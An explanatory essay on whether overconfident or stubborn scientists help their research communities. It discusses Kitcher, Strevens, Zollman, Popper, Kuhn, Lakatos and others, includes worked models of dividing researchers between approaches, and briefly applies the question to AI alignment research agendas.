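# Whether overconfident researchers help a scientific community, and whether alignment research is such a case

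## What does it mean to say that overconfident researchers can help science?

Philosophers in social epistemology, which studies how groups of people find things out, have long suspected that good reasoning for a single scientist can differ from good reasoning for a scientific community. For example, an overconfident scientist has more faith in her research program than her evidence warrants. That is a mistake on her part, but her field may learn more because of it, since she keeps working on an idea that colleagues with better judgment would have dropped. The same may be true in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, where researchers are trying several very different approaches and nobody knows which of them will work.

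Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrated the claim with continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous demonstrations that the forces needed to move continents would be impossibly large. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. If the geophysical arguments were as strong as they seemed, du Toit's choice was irrational, but Kitcher still thought geology was better off than if du Toit had also given up.

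The example makes stubbornness look good because geologists now accept that continents move. But Kitcher said much the same about Joseph Priestley, who kept defending phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly release, after nearly every other chemist had abandoned it. Priestley was wrong and probably unreasonable, but it was "no bad thing" for the community of chemists that somebody gave the theory every last chance. So the supposed benefit comes from testing the theory, whether or not the stubborn person turns out to be right.

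### Credence and calibration

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. Calibration is how closely credences match outcomes. Suppose a biologist makes 20 predictions about her experiments, each with a credence of 70%. If about 14 come true, she is well calibrated. If only 8 come true, she is overconfident, and a credence of around 40% would have been better calibrated.

Calibration can be measured only over many predictions. One failed prediction made with 70% confidence is very weak evidence of overconfidence, because three in ten such predictions should fail. This makes overconfidence about research programs hard to study, since a scientist may have only two or three programs in a career. A person can also be calibrated and know almost nothing. If one in ten new approaches in a field works out, someone who gives each a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but has no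 idea which one to work on.

Overconfidence, in the sense that matters here, is credence in one's own program, or precision in one's estimates, beyond what one's evidence supports. Psychologists have used the word for several different things. In 2008 Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, sorted the literature into three:

- Overestimation is thinking too well of one's own performance or chance of success. A student who believes she got five quiz questions right, when she got three, has overestimated her score.
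- Overprecision is too much certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. When researchers ask people for the length of the Nile and similar quantities, and have them give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer, the ranges contain it less than half the time.
- Overplacement is ranking oneself too high among other people, as when a student guesses that she came top and half the class beat her.

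The claim that overconfident researchers help science is mostly about overestimation, and to a lesser extent about overprecision. Suppose the evidence gives a researcher's program a 10% chance of working. If she believes the chance is 40%, she may choose it over a rival program that she puts at 30%. If she is also far too sure of her 40%, she will stay with it through several years of bad results, because they will hardly change her estimate. Overplacement alone doesn't lead her to choose the program or stay with it, since a scientist can think she is the best in her field and still work on what everyone else is working on. Overestimation doesn't help either if everyone overestimates every program's chances by the same amount, because the programs keep the same ranking and researchers make the same choices.

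The three forms of overconfidence do not always occur together. Moore and Healy report that on hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own results while believing that they did worse than others. On easy tasks, both errors reverse. This evidence comes from quizzes, which are very different from research programs, but if the pattern carries over, a modest scientist working on a very hard problem could still be far too hopeful about solving it.

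They explain the pattern by noting that people have imperfect information about how they did, so their estimates land somewhere between what they expected beforehand and what their experience of the task suggests. Someone who expects to get five questions right on a quiz, finds it unexpectedly hard and gets two might reasonably guess three or four. That guess is too high, but it is what she would get by applying Bayes's law, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to the information she has. A person can therefore be more hopeful than events later justify without being more hopeful than her evidence allows, and only the latter is overconfidence in the sense used here. Even if many research programs in a field failed, the people running them may have been sensible.

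### Believing in a program and pursuing it

Pursuit means working on a theory or an agenda, which a person can do without believing in it. A doctoral student may spend four years on her supervisor's hypothesis while privately thinking it has a one in five chance of being true.

Scientists could each believe what the evidence favors and still divide their work among several theories, which would give the community variety without anyone having to be wrong. Kitcher found this answer incomplete. A scientist who wants only to have true beliefs of her own has no reason to work on a theory she thinks is probably false, since doing so will probably lead her to more falsehoods. The work makes sense for her once she cares about what the community eventually learns and sees herself as one member with one job. Kitcher called scientists who would do this "altruistically rational" and admitted that they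 were an even more bloodless ideal than the picture of science that historians and sociologists had already attacked.

Overconfidence can help here because a person who sincerely believes in the neglected theory needs no altruism to work on it. But if the community needs only the work, then a salary, curiosity or a supervisor's instruction might get it done just as well.

One goal for a scientific community is a division of cognitive labor, in which its researchers spread out over rival approaches to the same problem. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2010) describes this as unplanned coordination, in which scientists divide themselves among the approaches by responding to their own findings, to what they learn from others, and to grants, prizes and prestige.

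*Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* describes transient diversity, a term from the philosopher Kevin Zollman, as parallel exploration of rival theories that continues until the community can identify the best one and converge on it. The requirement that the diversity end matters for overconfidence, because a stubborn minority that never changes its mind leaves its field divided, which is also a failure by this standard.

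### Reliable groups with unreliable members

In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks prove that, in one idealized setting, a group can be more trustworthy than the people in it. They model scientists who repeatedly choose which theory to test, and who see their own results and those of their immediate colleagues. A scientist counts as reliable if, whatever the world is like, her chance of working on the best theory approaches one as inquiry goes on.

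If a scientist has a favorite theory, she tests it in round *n* with probability 1/*n*, and otherwise tests whichever theory has done best so far. By round 100, the chance that she tests a theory because it is her favorite is only one in a hundred, but this chance shrinks slowly enough that she never abandons the theory for good. Working alone, she can easily go wrong, because she tests only her favorite and the current leader. If the best theory is neither, she may never find out how good it is.

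The result is different if she belongs to a connected community where each theory has at least one such devotee. Someone then keeps trying the best theory. That researcher's neighbors see that it does well and adopt it, their neighbors do the same, and eventually everyone is working on that theory or one equally good. The group is certain to succeed in the long run, even though no member's method would guarantee success in isolation. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues think this is arguably a fair picture of cognitive psychology, where researchers with rival accounts of human concepts each concentrate on a preferred theory but can still change course when the evidence is compelling.

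The theorem shows that the claim about overconfidence is coherent, but it provides only a little support for the claim's truth. The guarantee holds in the limit of endless inquiry, and we can't infer from it how long a real field would have to wait. The model's devotees are also milder than Priestley, since they spend most of their time on whichever theory is currently winning. A more serious problem is that the model describes what scientists do but not what they believe, a choice the paper defends at some length. A devotee in the model could be overconfident, or she could judge her theory's chances accurately and work on it because she has a grant to do so.

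Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also prove that a group succeeds if every member uses a method that would lead her to the best theory no matter who her colleagues were or how badly they reasoned. So although unreliable members can help make a group reliable, a community with good enough individual methods does not need them.

Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, accept that irrational members can in principle make up a rational group, but they urge skepticism about claims to have found a real case. Their main example is the information cascade, in which people choose one after another and begin to copy earlier choices at the expense of their own evidence. The group can then gain from members who go against the crowd. Rich and Liu think it more fruitful to treat this as cooperation in acquiring knowledge than as a rescue by irrational people. The same caution applies to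 the stubborn scientist, because from the outside a person who overrates her program looks much like one who knows it is a long shot and thinks somebody ought to try it.

### Alignment agendas

An alignment agenda is a sustained research program on one approach to making AI systems act as intended. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computations a trained neural network performs, so that people can check them. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check on their own, for example by having other AI systems point out flaws in that work.

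An agenda of this kind can take up years of a researcher's time and a good part of a funder's budget. The field therefore has its own division of cognitive labor, which can go wrong if nearly everyone works on one agenda or if people spend years on an agenda that has stopped producing results. A researcher who is too optimistic about an unpopular agenda might save it from neglect, but she might equally keep it going after it has stopped being useful.

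### Three conditions

*Individual vs. Group Epistemic Rationality*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, gives an example that helps show when overconfidence can benefit a group. A hundred people each give an idea a 99% chance of being correct. Any of them could search for a flaw at a cost of one dollar in effort, and finding one would be worth ten dollars to each person. Because the search has a 1% chance of finding a flaw, its expected value is ten cents to the searcher and ten dollars to the group. The group would benefit from the search, but no calibrated person will pay for it. Now suppose one member wrongly gives the idea only an 80% chance. She values the search at two dollars, so she carries it out. She is too skeptical of the popular idea, and therefore overconfident about her chance of refuting it.

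For the claim to hold in a real field, three things must be true.

1. Calibrated researchers would explore too little. In the example they fail because the searcher bears the whole cost and gets a hundredth of the benefit. In science there is the further worry that people who read the same evidence correctly will crowd onto whichever approach looks best. Where neither problem arises, a miscalibrated researcher only wastes her own time and other people's money.

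2. Overconfidence corrects the shortfall. It has to attach to approaches that others neglect, in a suitable number of people, and it has to yield before it does more harm than good. If all hundred people made the same error, all hundred would think the search worth a dollar, and the group could spend a hundred dollars on a job that is worth ten. One commenter on the post doubted that human error would be so obliging, since individual errors are mostly group errors too. The post itself allows that the natural spread of confidence may already be too wide. Simulations of stubborn scientists bear on this condition more directly than anything else.

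3. Nothing cheaper corrects it as well. Other commenters proposed that the hundred people take turns at searching for flaws, or that each roll a die and search if it comes up one. The reply was that coordination has costs, and the example does stipulate that these people cannot cheaply collect taxes or enforce contracts. Scientific communities have funders, employers and journals, so they are not in that position. Overconfidence has competitors even without a central authority: *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* lists noisy communication and sparse social networks beside individual inertia among the things that keep a group's options open. And overconfidence has costs of its own, because a person who misjudges her program will probably also misjudge what to tell students, funders and the public about it. One commenter wanted institutions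 in which a scientist's irrational skepticism could affect her motivation to look for flaws and nothing else. Paying a calibrated person the dollar comes close to that, and she can go on believing that the idea is 99% likely to be right.

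## Why would well-calibrated scientists explore too little?

Calibrated scientists who share their evidence will tend to agree about which approach is most promising. If each works on the approach she favors, they will all work on the same one. Kitcher introduced the problem with an invented moment in the history of chemistry. Suppose that just before noon on April 23, 1787, the phlogiston theory had a probability of 0.51 given the evidence and Lavoisier's new chemistry had 0.49, and that an experiment at noon reversed the two figures. Perfectly rational chemists would all have sided with phlogiston that morning and with Lavoisier once they heard the result. Anyone in charge of the chemists would want to keep some of them on each theory, because the evidence was so evenly balanced.

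In another of his examples, chemists want to know the structure of a very important molecule, and they can use one of two methods: studying X-ray photographs, or guessing and building toy models. Everyone agrees that a given chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so everyone uses X-rays. But only model building could have revealed this structure, so the chemists still haven't found it.

*research motivations and the division of cognitive labor*, a LessWrong post, objects that scientists who only wanted the truth wouldn't settle on a theory because it is slightly ahead. That would be like calling a close election with half the votes uncounted, and a truth-seeker would rather explore both theories. Many real scientists may well be like that, but they would be what Kitcher called altruistically rational, unlike his chemists.

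### Ten researchers and two approaches

Suppose a field has ten researchers and two approaches to a problem, A and B, exactly one of which can work. All ten have read the same evidence and think A has a 70% chance of being the right approach and B a 30% chance. Each researcher on the right approach has an independent 20% chance of solving the problem. If *n* people work on the right approach, they all fail with probability 0.8^*n*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8^*n*.

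With all ten on A, the field solves the problem with probability 0.7 × (1 − 0.8^10), or 62.5%. With seven on A and three on B, the probability is 0.7 × (1 − 0.8^7) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.8^3), or 70.0%.

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 62.5% |
| 9 | 1 | 66.6% |
| 8 | 2 | 69.1% |
| 7 | 3 | 70.0% |
| 6 | 4 | 69.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 67.2% |
| 4 | 6 | 63.5% |
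| 3 | 7 | 57.9% |

The tenth researcher on A is nearly redundant. She makes a difference only if A is right, the other nine fail and she succeeds, which has a probability of 1.9%. If she worked alone on B instead, she would add 6 percentage points to the field's chance of success. But with seven of the ten on B, the field does worse than if all ten had worked on A.

Kitcher derived the best split for cases like this. He assumed that *n* workers on an approach succeed with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the approach's chance of success with unlimited labor and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. With *N* workers, the best number to put on the more promising approach is (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/2*k*. In the example, *k* is about 0.22, and the formula gives 6.9 people on A.

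Splitting up makes sense when there are many researchers, when each of them helps a lot, or when the two approaches have similar prospects. If there were only four researchers, they should all work on A. If the ten researchers had correctly given A a 90% chance, sending even one of them to B would have lowered the field's chances.

### When credit spreads researchers out

Kitcher thought selfish scientists might do better than high-minded ones. Suppose they want a prize for solving the problem, and everyone on the successful approach is equally likely to win it. A researcher's chance of winning is then her approach's chance of success divided by the number of people working on it. As A becomes crowded, her chance of winning falls, and at some point she would do better on B. Kitcher showed that under some conditions this leads scientists to divide themselves roughly in proportion to the approaches'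 prospects.

This doesn't work for the ten researchers. The tenth researcher on A expects a tenth of 0.625, or 0.0625 of a prize. Alone on B she would expect 0.060, so she stays on A. Anyone who started on B would want to switch, since a researcher can expect at most 0.060 on B and at least 0.0625 on A. Kitcher's result requires that a proportional share of the workforce be almost certain to succeed if B is the right approach. Here that share is three people, who would have only a 49% chance.

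Larger fields do better, because an eleventh researcher would expect a share of only 0.058 from working on A and so would choose B. In a field of twenty, four researchers choose B under equal sharing, although eight would be best. With four on B, the field succeeds with probability 85.7%, compared with 69.2% if everyone works on A and 90.2% with the best split.

But a large field can also get stuck. Some approaches are unlikely to produce anything until enough people work on them, so a researcher who switches alone gains nothing. Kitcher noted that a laboratory director may be able to switch when an individual can't, because she can take a whole group with her.

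In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) used similar reasoning to defend the priority rule, which gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and little or nothing to anyone else, even a scientist who finishes a week later. A second discovery of the same fact usually brings society little extra benefit, and Strevens argued that the rule is especially good at allocating effort among research programs in such situations.

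He compared it with a scheme he called Marge, which rewards scientists for what they add to their project's probability of success. Marge would produce the ideal 7/3 split among the ten researchers, because a tenth person on A adds very little. If everyone on the right approach is equally likely to finish first, the priority rule gives each researcher the same expected credit as equal sharing, so all ten stay on A. But priority is much easier to administer, since people can usually find out who published first and can rarely find out how much one scientist improved a project's odds.

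The defense also assumes that the first discovery is real. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the priority rule systematically discourages replication, which means repeating studies to check their results. If many published findings are false, a second success may be quite valuable.

Nakajima's July 2026 preprint, *The Shared Discovery Paradox*, describes a starker case of crowding. One of sixteen boxes contains a jackpot, and eight searchers can each open one box. Each searcher has a private clue that names the right box 20% of the time. If they all follow their own clues, the group finds the jackpot 83.2% of the time. If they pool their clues and all open the most frequently named box, they find it only 38.3% of the time, even though the pooled recommendation is almost twice as accurate as a single clue. A planner who uses the pooled clues to send one searcher to each of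 the eight most likely boxes succeeds 85.9% of the time.

Nakajima also lets the searchers choose for themselves after pooling their clues. When people who open the right box split the prize equally, the group succeeds 59.9% of the time, because too many still pick the same box. A prize paid only to someone who finds the jackpot alone gives searchers a reason to spread out over the eight most likely boxes. Like Marge, this prize rewards people for what they add to the group's chances.

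A searcher who trusted her own clue over the pooled ones would be overconfident, but a group of eight such searchers would do very well. The planner does slightly better, without misleading anyone. The model exaggerates the harm of crowding, because a second person at the same box adds nothing, while a second researcher on the same approach usually helps. Private clues are less useful when most searchers copy from a common source. The paradox disappears when evidence is abundant, because the consensus is then almost always right.

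### What scientists would have to know

Scientists can respond to credit as Kitcher and Strevens imagined only if they know how many people are working on each approach and how that number affects the approach's chances of success. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) doubted that scientists usually know either. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project under the Marge reward scheme.

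They first scattered the scientists over a surface 35 units across, where distance represented how hard it is to communicate, and limited how far each scientist could see. When scientists could see about 24 units, they could see everyone, and they divided themselves well between the two projects. At 12 units or less, most chose the easier project, even though there were enough scientists that more should have worked on the harder one. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder project. A scientist who sees only a few colleagues on the easier project overestimates how much she would add to it.

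Muldoon and Weisberg then let every scientist see all the others again, but varied the scientists' estimates of how easy the projects were. The estimates were correct on average, but up to 7% of the scientists still ended up on the wrong project, and nearly 12% did when one project was much easier than the other. The mistake always favored the easier project with 500 scientists but the harder one with 50, so the direction of the error is hard to generalize. They were more confident that the priority rule would make crowding worse, perhaps leaving nobody on the project less likely to succeed.

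Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman's objection that varied estimates might solve Kitcher's problem, because scientists who disagree won't all choose the same approach. Viola adds that scientists might also all agree on the wrong answer. Muldoon and Weisberg's last simulation gives Goldman some support. When scientists could see only 5 to 9 units, varied estimates improved the division of labor, because some scientists underestimated the difficulty of the harder project and went to work on it. Their overconfidence made up for their colleagues' ignorance of how crowded the other project was. When scientists could see further, varied estimates made the crowding worse.

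In *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, Heesen asked whether credit could produce a good mixture of scientists who take big risks and scientists who play it safe. In his model, a scientist chooses how much impact to aim for and how likely she wants to be to succeed. The higher she sets either one, the longer each project takes. Her expected credit per year is a project's impact times its chance of success times the number of projects she can complete in a year, and Heesen proved that exactly one combination maximizes it. Two scientists will therefore choose differently only if they face different trade-offs, perhaps because one has a talent for ambitious work. There is no reason to expect such talents to be distributed in the proportions that would be best for science.

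A prize committee could pay extra for high-impact work, but this would generally push everyone toward risk. Suppose the ideal community has 60% risk-takers, but only 30% of scientists in a real one are predisposed to take risks. Changing the rewards can't turn only some of the cautious scientists into risk-takers without affecting equally cautious colleagues. Heesen called this "not quite a disagreement" with Strevens, who was concerned with how many people work on each problem. But Heesen thought the best credit scheme for Strevens's purpose might be the wrong one for getting enough risk-takers.

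Heesen's scientists act on their own estimates of the trade-off, which could be mistaken. A scientist who overrates her chances of succeeding at ambitious projects may therefore choose riskier work than a well-calibrated one would for the same rewards. Overconfidence could then add variety that credit can't, though it would add the right amount only by luck.

Credit may also make scientists too cautious. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, argue that incentives to work hard conflict with incentives to take risks. Institutions can't easily see how hard scientists work, so they reward results, which gives scientists good reason to avoid projects that will probably fail.

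### Letting other people explore

In the examples so far, researchers divide themselves up once and then wait to see whether anyone succeeds. Real scientists learn as they go and can change course, which gives them another reason to explore too little. *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (Kummerfeld and Zollman, 2016) models this process as a bandit problem, in which one chooses repeatedly between options with unknown success rates and learns about an option only by trying it. A doctor choosing between an established treatment and a new one faces much the same problem.

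Each scientist in the model usually picks the option that has done best so far, but with a small probability, ε, she explores by trying another. Exploring tends to give her worse results in the short run, but everyone who sees those results learns from them. So each scientist would like her colleagues to have a high ε while she keeps her own low. When everyone reasons this way, the community explores less than is good for its members. Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that leaving scientists alone is not always efficient, and that encouraging unpopular, risky work would sometimes improve results.

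A scientist may know that somebody ought to test the unlikely option and still prefer that somebody else do it. This differs from the crowding of the ten researchers, too few of whom worked on B because it looked worse to each of them. Scientists who get credit for what they find have less reason to hold back than scientists in the model, who gain only the information.

There is some experimental evidence that people free-ride on one another's exploration. Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, gave subjects a bandit problem in which what one person learned was useful to everyone. The subjects behaved as if they were strategically free-riding, but they also switched actions more often than the theory predicted, and some became "lonely pioneers" who explored alone. So some people still explored even in a setting designed to tempt them into free-riding. We can't infer from the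 experiment how often scientists with careers at stake would behave like the pioneers.

When an organization gets the benefits of its own exploration, it may explore a great deal. In *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff*, Zhuo (2025) studied nearly a million experimental trials that structural biology labs ran across more than 300,000 projects between 2000 and 2015. The labs' choices closely resembled a rule of judging each project by the top of its range of plausible returns, which gives uncertain projects a bonus. Simulations suggested that this exploration made the labs substantially more productive. A lab can follow this optimistic rule even if it estimates each project's average return accurately.

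### Overconfidence as a source of effort

The free-rider problem applies to scientific knowledge in general. Economists regard this knowledge as a public good because, as Scientific American explains, even a researcher's competitors may use her results once she publishes them. Researchers therefore have too little incentive to produce knowledge, like the hundred people who wouldn't pay a dollar to look for a flaw.

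*Individual vs. Group Epistemic Rationality* uses this to defend a spread of confidence around the level the evidence supports. A new idea needs people to develop its applications and people to look for its flaws. Someone overconfident about the idea will work harder on applications, and someone too skeptical will work harder on finding flaws. Since both kinds of work tend to get too little effort, both errors can bring effort closer to the useful level.

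Skepticism may also make a person better at finding flaws. People judge an argument partly by whether they already believe its conclusion, a tendency known as belief bias. If scientists all correctly give an idea a 99.9% chance of being true, they may read the arguments for it too generously and miss a flaw that a doubter would have caught. Paying them to look for flaws wouldn't entirely solve this.

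But research may sometimes attract too much effort. The tenth researcher on A adds only 1.9 percentage points to the field's chances, but her expected share of the prize is more than 6%. If the prize were worth as much to her as the solution is to society, A would attract too many people, and overconfidence would make the waste worse. The public-good argument is strongest where the rewards are small compared with the value of the knowledge. That is plausible for much basic research, but less so for a race to a lucrative patent.

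The argument also implies that research attracts overconfident people. Someone who overrates her ideas expects more success and recognition from research than a calibrated person would, so she will accept a lower salary to do it. She can then outcompete equally able people for positions, and overconfident people may end up producing most of the science.

The same reasoning seems to apply to people who open pizza parlors, and not everyone can be more overconfident than average. The corollary holds only if people are more overconfident about research than about their other options. This is most plausible in theoretical fields, where feedback is slow and weak. A theorist can believe in a bad idea for decades, whereas the owner of a bad pizza parlor loses money within months. If people who are overconfident about research do go into it, a field may already have plenty of overconfidence, and more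 would not necessarily help.

More faith in A among the ten researchers would only add to the crowding. But suppose three of them give B a 40% chance when the evidence supports 30%. If they care only about working on the right approach, they will still choose A, because they think it is more likely to be right. If they care about credit and share it equally, this small error is enough to send all three to B, and the field gets the ideal split of seven on A and three on B. If all ten give B a 60% chance, seven go to B, and the field's chance of success falls to 57.9%, below the 62.5% it would have with calibrated researchers.

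## Who has argued that stubborn scientists are good for science, and on what grounds?

Philosophers of science defended stubborn scientists well before Kitcher worked out how a field should divide its researchers between two approaches. They gave different reasons and allowed different amounts of stubbornness. Some of their reasons leave room for a scientist who is overconfident in her theory, while others require only that she keep working on it.

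### Popper and Kuhn on dogmatism

Karl Popper, best known for the view that scientists should try to refute their own theories, also wrote in a 1975 essay that "a limited amount of dogmatism is necessary for progress." He argued that a theory needs determined defenders before anyone can find out how much it can explain. Early observations that contradict a theory are sometimes mistaken, and sometimes a small change to the theory can account for them. If scientists dropped the theory at once, they would never find this out, and they would accept its replacement without having tested it against a serious rival.

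Popper wanted dogmatism to stay limited. He thought intolerant dogmatism was one of the main obstacles to science, and that scientists should worry whenever one theory had something like a monopoly. In a 1963 passage that Today in Science History reproduces, he described the history of science as partly a history of obstinacy. He thought science was unusual because people systematically criticize its errors and fairly often correct them.

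*Popper's Flirt with Dogmatism* objects that Popper had no objective measure of how much dogmatism is right, so nothing stops it from spreading. This is a problem if he meant to advise individual scientists, because a scientist trying to be moderately dogmatic can always decide that she hasn't reached the limit yet.

Thomas Kuhn gave commitment a much bigger role. He thought that scientists mostly work within a paradigm, a set of theories, methods and model solutions that their field takes for granted, which lets them work on detailed puzzles instead of arguing about fundamentals. This commitment helps even if the paradigm is wrong, because a scientist who knows exactly what result to expect can more easily notice a different one. If the field resists giving up its paradigm, only the deepest problems will overturn it.

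In "Normal Science and its Dangers", a reply to Kuhn's essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970), Popper accepted that dogmatic scientists have a role to play. He objected that Kuhn was content for a single dogma to dominate a whole field for long periods.

Kuhn also argued that disagreement among scientists is useful. Scientists share values such as accuracy, simplicity and scope, but they weigh them differently, so two reasonable people can back different theories on the same evidence. Kuhn suggested that this spreads a community's risk. If everybody took up each new theory, nobody would stay with one long enough to develop it, but if nobody ever took up a new theory, there would be no scientific revolutions.

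Kuhn thought that Priestley had resisted the new chemistry for an unreasonably long time, but that historians couldn't identify a moment when his resistance became unscientific. At most, they could say that someone who still resists after the whole profession has converted is no longer a scientist. Kitcher judged such holdouts less harshly.

Scholars disagree about whether Kuhn was defending dogmatism. Schindler finds no textual evidence that Kuhn's ordinary scientists are dogmatic or uncritical, and argues that they have good reasons for their commitment to the paradigm. If so, they aren't overconfident. Kuhn's argument about risk doesn't require overconfidence either, since scientists can disagree about how much simplicity matters without anyone misjudging the evidence.

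Rowbottom (2011), in *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*, proposes to resolve the dispute at the level of the group, where some scientists can develop a theory while others attack it. The question is then how many of each a field needs. Popper and Kuhn, by contrast, both seemed to want all scientists to behave in much the same way at any given time.

### Lakatos and Feyerabend on how long to wait

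Imre Lakatos tried to be more precise about when stubbornness is reasonable. In his account, a research program has a hard core of claims that its members protect and a belt of assumptions that they change when predictions fail. For example, when Uranus strayed from its calculated path in the nineteenth century, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They found the planet, Neptune, in 1846. Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune's position, later proposed another unknown planet to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for this planet for decades, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually explained the discrepancy by replacing Newton's law of gravity.

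Le Verrier protected the hard core in both cases, so his stubbornness alone can't explain why one worked and the other didn't. Lakatos called a program progressive if its members' changes lead to new predictions and at least some of these come true, and degenerating if the changes only explain away failures after the fact.

A degenerating program can recover, and Lakatos didn't want to forbid anyone from working on one. Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's test then had no force, because if scientists may wait for a degenerating program to recover, they could always justify waiting a little longer.

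Lakatos replied in 1971 that people could stay with a degenerating program as long as they didn't deny its poor record. Journal editors could still refuse their papers, and research foundations could refuse them money. He thought it was perfectly rational to take a risk, and irrational only to deceive oneself about it. His argument therefore defends scientists who pursue a long shot knowing that it is one, but not scientists who are overconfident about it.

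Feyerabend recommended tenacity, meaning choosing a promising theory and sticking to it despite considerable difficulties. But he combined it with proliferation, meaning inventing and developing rivals to the accepted theory even when that theory is doing well. He argued that scientists may need a rival theory to discover the facts that refute the accepted one.

His favorite example was Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. Under the strict form of the second law of thermodynamics, a liquid at a uniform temperature can't steadily convert heat into motion. The jiggling particles violate this form of the law, but nobody could show this by measuring the heat exchanges directly, because they were too small. Einstein worked out what to measure by using a rival theory, in which heat is the motion of molecules. If physicists had given up on molecules because the strict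 law seemed so well confirmed, they might never have found out that it was false.

Feyerabend values tenacity here because it keeps rival theories alive, so his argument doesn't support a field in which everyone is tenacious about the same theory. He also limited the kind of tenacity he would accept from an individual. In 1964 he distinguished cranks from respectable thinkers by what they do after adopting an idea, however strange the idea is. A crank defends it in its original form and won't admit that it faces difficulties, while a respectable thinker studies the objections and develops the idea in detail.

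### Hull on rivals who check

David Hull, who had closely observed biologists fighting over how to classify living things, made a different argument in *Science as a Process* (1988). Scientists want credit, and they get it when other scientists use their work. A scientist may be slow to find fault with her own theory, but her rivals are eager to, and anyone who plans to build on the theory has a reason to check it first. Hull concluded that objectivity in science is mainly a property of communities, and that individual scientists don't need much of it.

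Hull was stricter about dishonesty. He noted that scientists punish faked data more severely than stolen credit, because a theft hurts one colleague while false data can mislead everyone who relies on them. A stubborn scientist is therefore fairly safe if she reports her results honestly and her rivals have the means and the motive to check them. Hull's argument is much weaker in a field where checking is slow or nobody gets credit for it.

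Hull is more tolerant of real overconfidence than Lakatos was, but he mainly shows that a well-organized community can survive it. Showing that the community is better off with it would take a further argument.

### Individual vices as collective virtues

Smart (2017), in *Mandevillian intelligence*, proposes that mental traits usually seen as shortcomings in individuals can help a group to think well. He named the idea after Bernard Mandeville, who argued in the early eighteenth century that private vices such as greed and vanity could make a whole society prosper. Smart claims only that such traits help "on occasion", and he accepts that some individual vices harm groups and that groups can also do well without any.

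He begins with an experiment by Mason and colleagues in which people searched for the number between 0 and 100 that would earn the most points. Each person could see some of the others' guesses and scores. When the scores rose to a single peak, groups in which information spread quickly did well. When the best number was at the top of a narrow peak that was easy to miss, groups did better if each person saw only the guesses of close neighbors. Because they had fewer guesses to copy, fewer people settled on a good but inferior number before someone found the best one.

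Smart reasons that ignoring her neighbors' results affects a scientist much as being unable to see them would, so a stubborn scientist may protect her field from settling too early on the wrong theory. He also suggests that her stubbornness might eventually end, because an eccentric view is fairly easy to keep while her colleagues disagree with one another but becomes harder to keep as more of them agree.

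This mechanism is plausible, but the people in the experiment weren't stubborn, so it supports stubbornness only by analogy. The analogy also works for other things that slow the flow of information, and Smart mentions security rules, copyright law and computer systems that don't work well together. The claim that social pressure will wear the stubborn scientist down is an assumption, and people like Priestley are a reason to doubt it. Smart's evidence from real science is a remark by the philosopher Miriam Solomon about geologists in the debate over continental drift.

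Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011) give a more specific account of how bias could be useful. They argue that the function of human reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade other people and to evaluate other people's arguments. A person who wants to persuade needs arguments for her own side, so on this view confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's beliefs and neglect evidence against them, is a normal part of reasoning.

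Confirmation bias can also save a group a lot of work. If each member looks for the best arguments for the answer she already prefers, the group can get a thorough case for every answer, whereas members who each had to examine every answer would probably do so superficially. The members then test one another's arguments. This works only if they begin with different views and are willing to change their minds when somebody else has the better argument.

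Some of the evidence that groups reason well comes from a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Moshman and Geil (1998) found that 9% of students solved it alone, but 75% of groups did. Once somebody explains the answer, however, other people can see that it is right. Scientists with rival research programs rarely have such a decisive argument, and they may keep disagreeing for years.

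Criminal courts in many countries avoid this difficulty by having each lawyer argue one side as hard as she can and leaving the decision to an impartial judge or jury. A lawyer can argue well for a client she privately thinks is guilty. So a court can divide the work of argument between lawyers without anyone having biased beliefs.

Bland (2022), in *In defence of epistemic vices*, argues against what he calls vice essentialism, the view that intellectual vices have robustly bad effects on inquiry and explain few of its successes. He reviews the case that closed-mindedness, and even extreme deference to other people, can benefit a group. He adds recklessness, which in his sense includes making judgments before one is competent to make them. Such judgments are individually poor, but people have to make many of them to become competent. For example, someone can't become a reliable forecaster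 if she refuses to make forecasts until she is one.

Recklessness benefits the reckless person, but only if she gets clear feedback that she can act on. Bland notes that without such feedback, people tend to think their judgments are accurate even when they are wrong, and so develop an illusion of skill. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a scientist whose program needs twenty years to succeed or fail may make reckless judgments for most of her career without getting better at them.

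### When individual and group rationality come apart

Mayo-Wilson and colleagues cite Popper, Kuhn, Feyerabend and Hull among the philosophers who have defended what they call the independence thesis. The thesis is that rational individuals can form an irrational group and that irrational individuals can form a rational one. If both claims are true, rules for good reasoning by a single scientist can't simply be applied to a community, or vice versa.

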